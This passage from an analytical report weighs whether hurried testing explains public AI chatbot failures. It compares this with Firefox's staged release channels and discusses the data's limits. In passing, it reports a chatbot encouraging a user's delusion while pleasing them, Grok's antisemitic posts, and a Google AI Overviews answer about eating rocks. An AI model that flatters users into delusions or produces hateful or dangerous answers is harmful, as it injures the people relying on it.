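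Frequent releases also left room for long testing. Each version spent six weeks in each of three test channels before reaching the public, so it was tested for at least 18 weeks even though a new version came out every six. The channels had about 100,000, 1 million and 10 million users, and the finished browser had more than 100 million. A fault that affected one user in 100,000 would probably appear about once in the smallest channel and about ten times in the next, long before the public release.

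A chatbot company could copy these channels more easily than it could copy Mozilla's crash reporter, which detects when Firefox crashes and sends Mozilla a report. A chatbot that encourages a delusion keeps running normally, and the user may be pleased with it. The Firefox results are therefore a better guide to easily noticed faults, like Grok's antisemitic posts, than to the private harms alleged in the lawsuits.

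The studies also cover a single browser and only bugs linked to crashes. Mozilla changed in other ways during those years, and Khomh and colleagues found that some differences in how its developers worked were unrelated to the new schedule.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

The eleven failures are in the table because they happened in public. This makes it impossible to calculate how much haste raises the risk, even if every company revealed its testing times. For example, eight out of ten failed launches might have had hurried tests. If 80% of all launches were hurried, hurried launches were no more likely to fail than others. If only 40% were hurried, they were six times as likely to fail. Nobody outside the companies knows which percentage is closer to the truth.

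The cases also leave out harms that testing prevented. A company rarely has a reason to announce a fault it fixed before launch. The cancellation of GPT‑6.1 Astra became public partly because OpenAI had already planned its release. If there were many unannounced fixes, counting them would make testing look more valuable than it does here, and some of them may have depended on having enough time.

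Little is known about testing times, and most of it comes from former employees, anonymous staff and people suing the companies. They may be right, but they are more likely to speak up about a rushed launch than a careful one. The companies' denials are no easier to check, because the companies have seldom published their testing schedules.

Hindsight can also make a failure look easier to catch than it was. It is easy to think of a test for the answer about eating rocks after seeing it. Before the launch, Google's staff would have had to pick that test from thousands of others that seemed equally worth trying. This objection is strong for AI Overviews but weaker where the company had a warning, as Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI did.

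A fairer comparison would need records of every launch, including those where nothing went wrong. Companies would have to disclose how long they tested the final version, how quickly they gave more people access, which warnings they overruled and what harm they later found. Researchers could then compare rushed and slower launches of similar products, as Cohen and colleagues compared drugs for the same disease.
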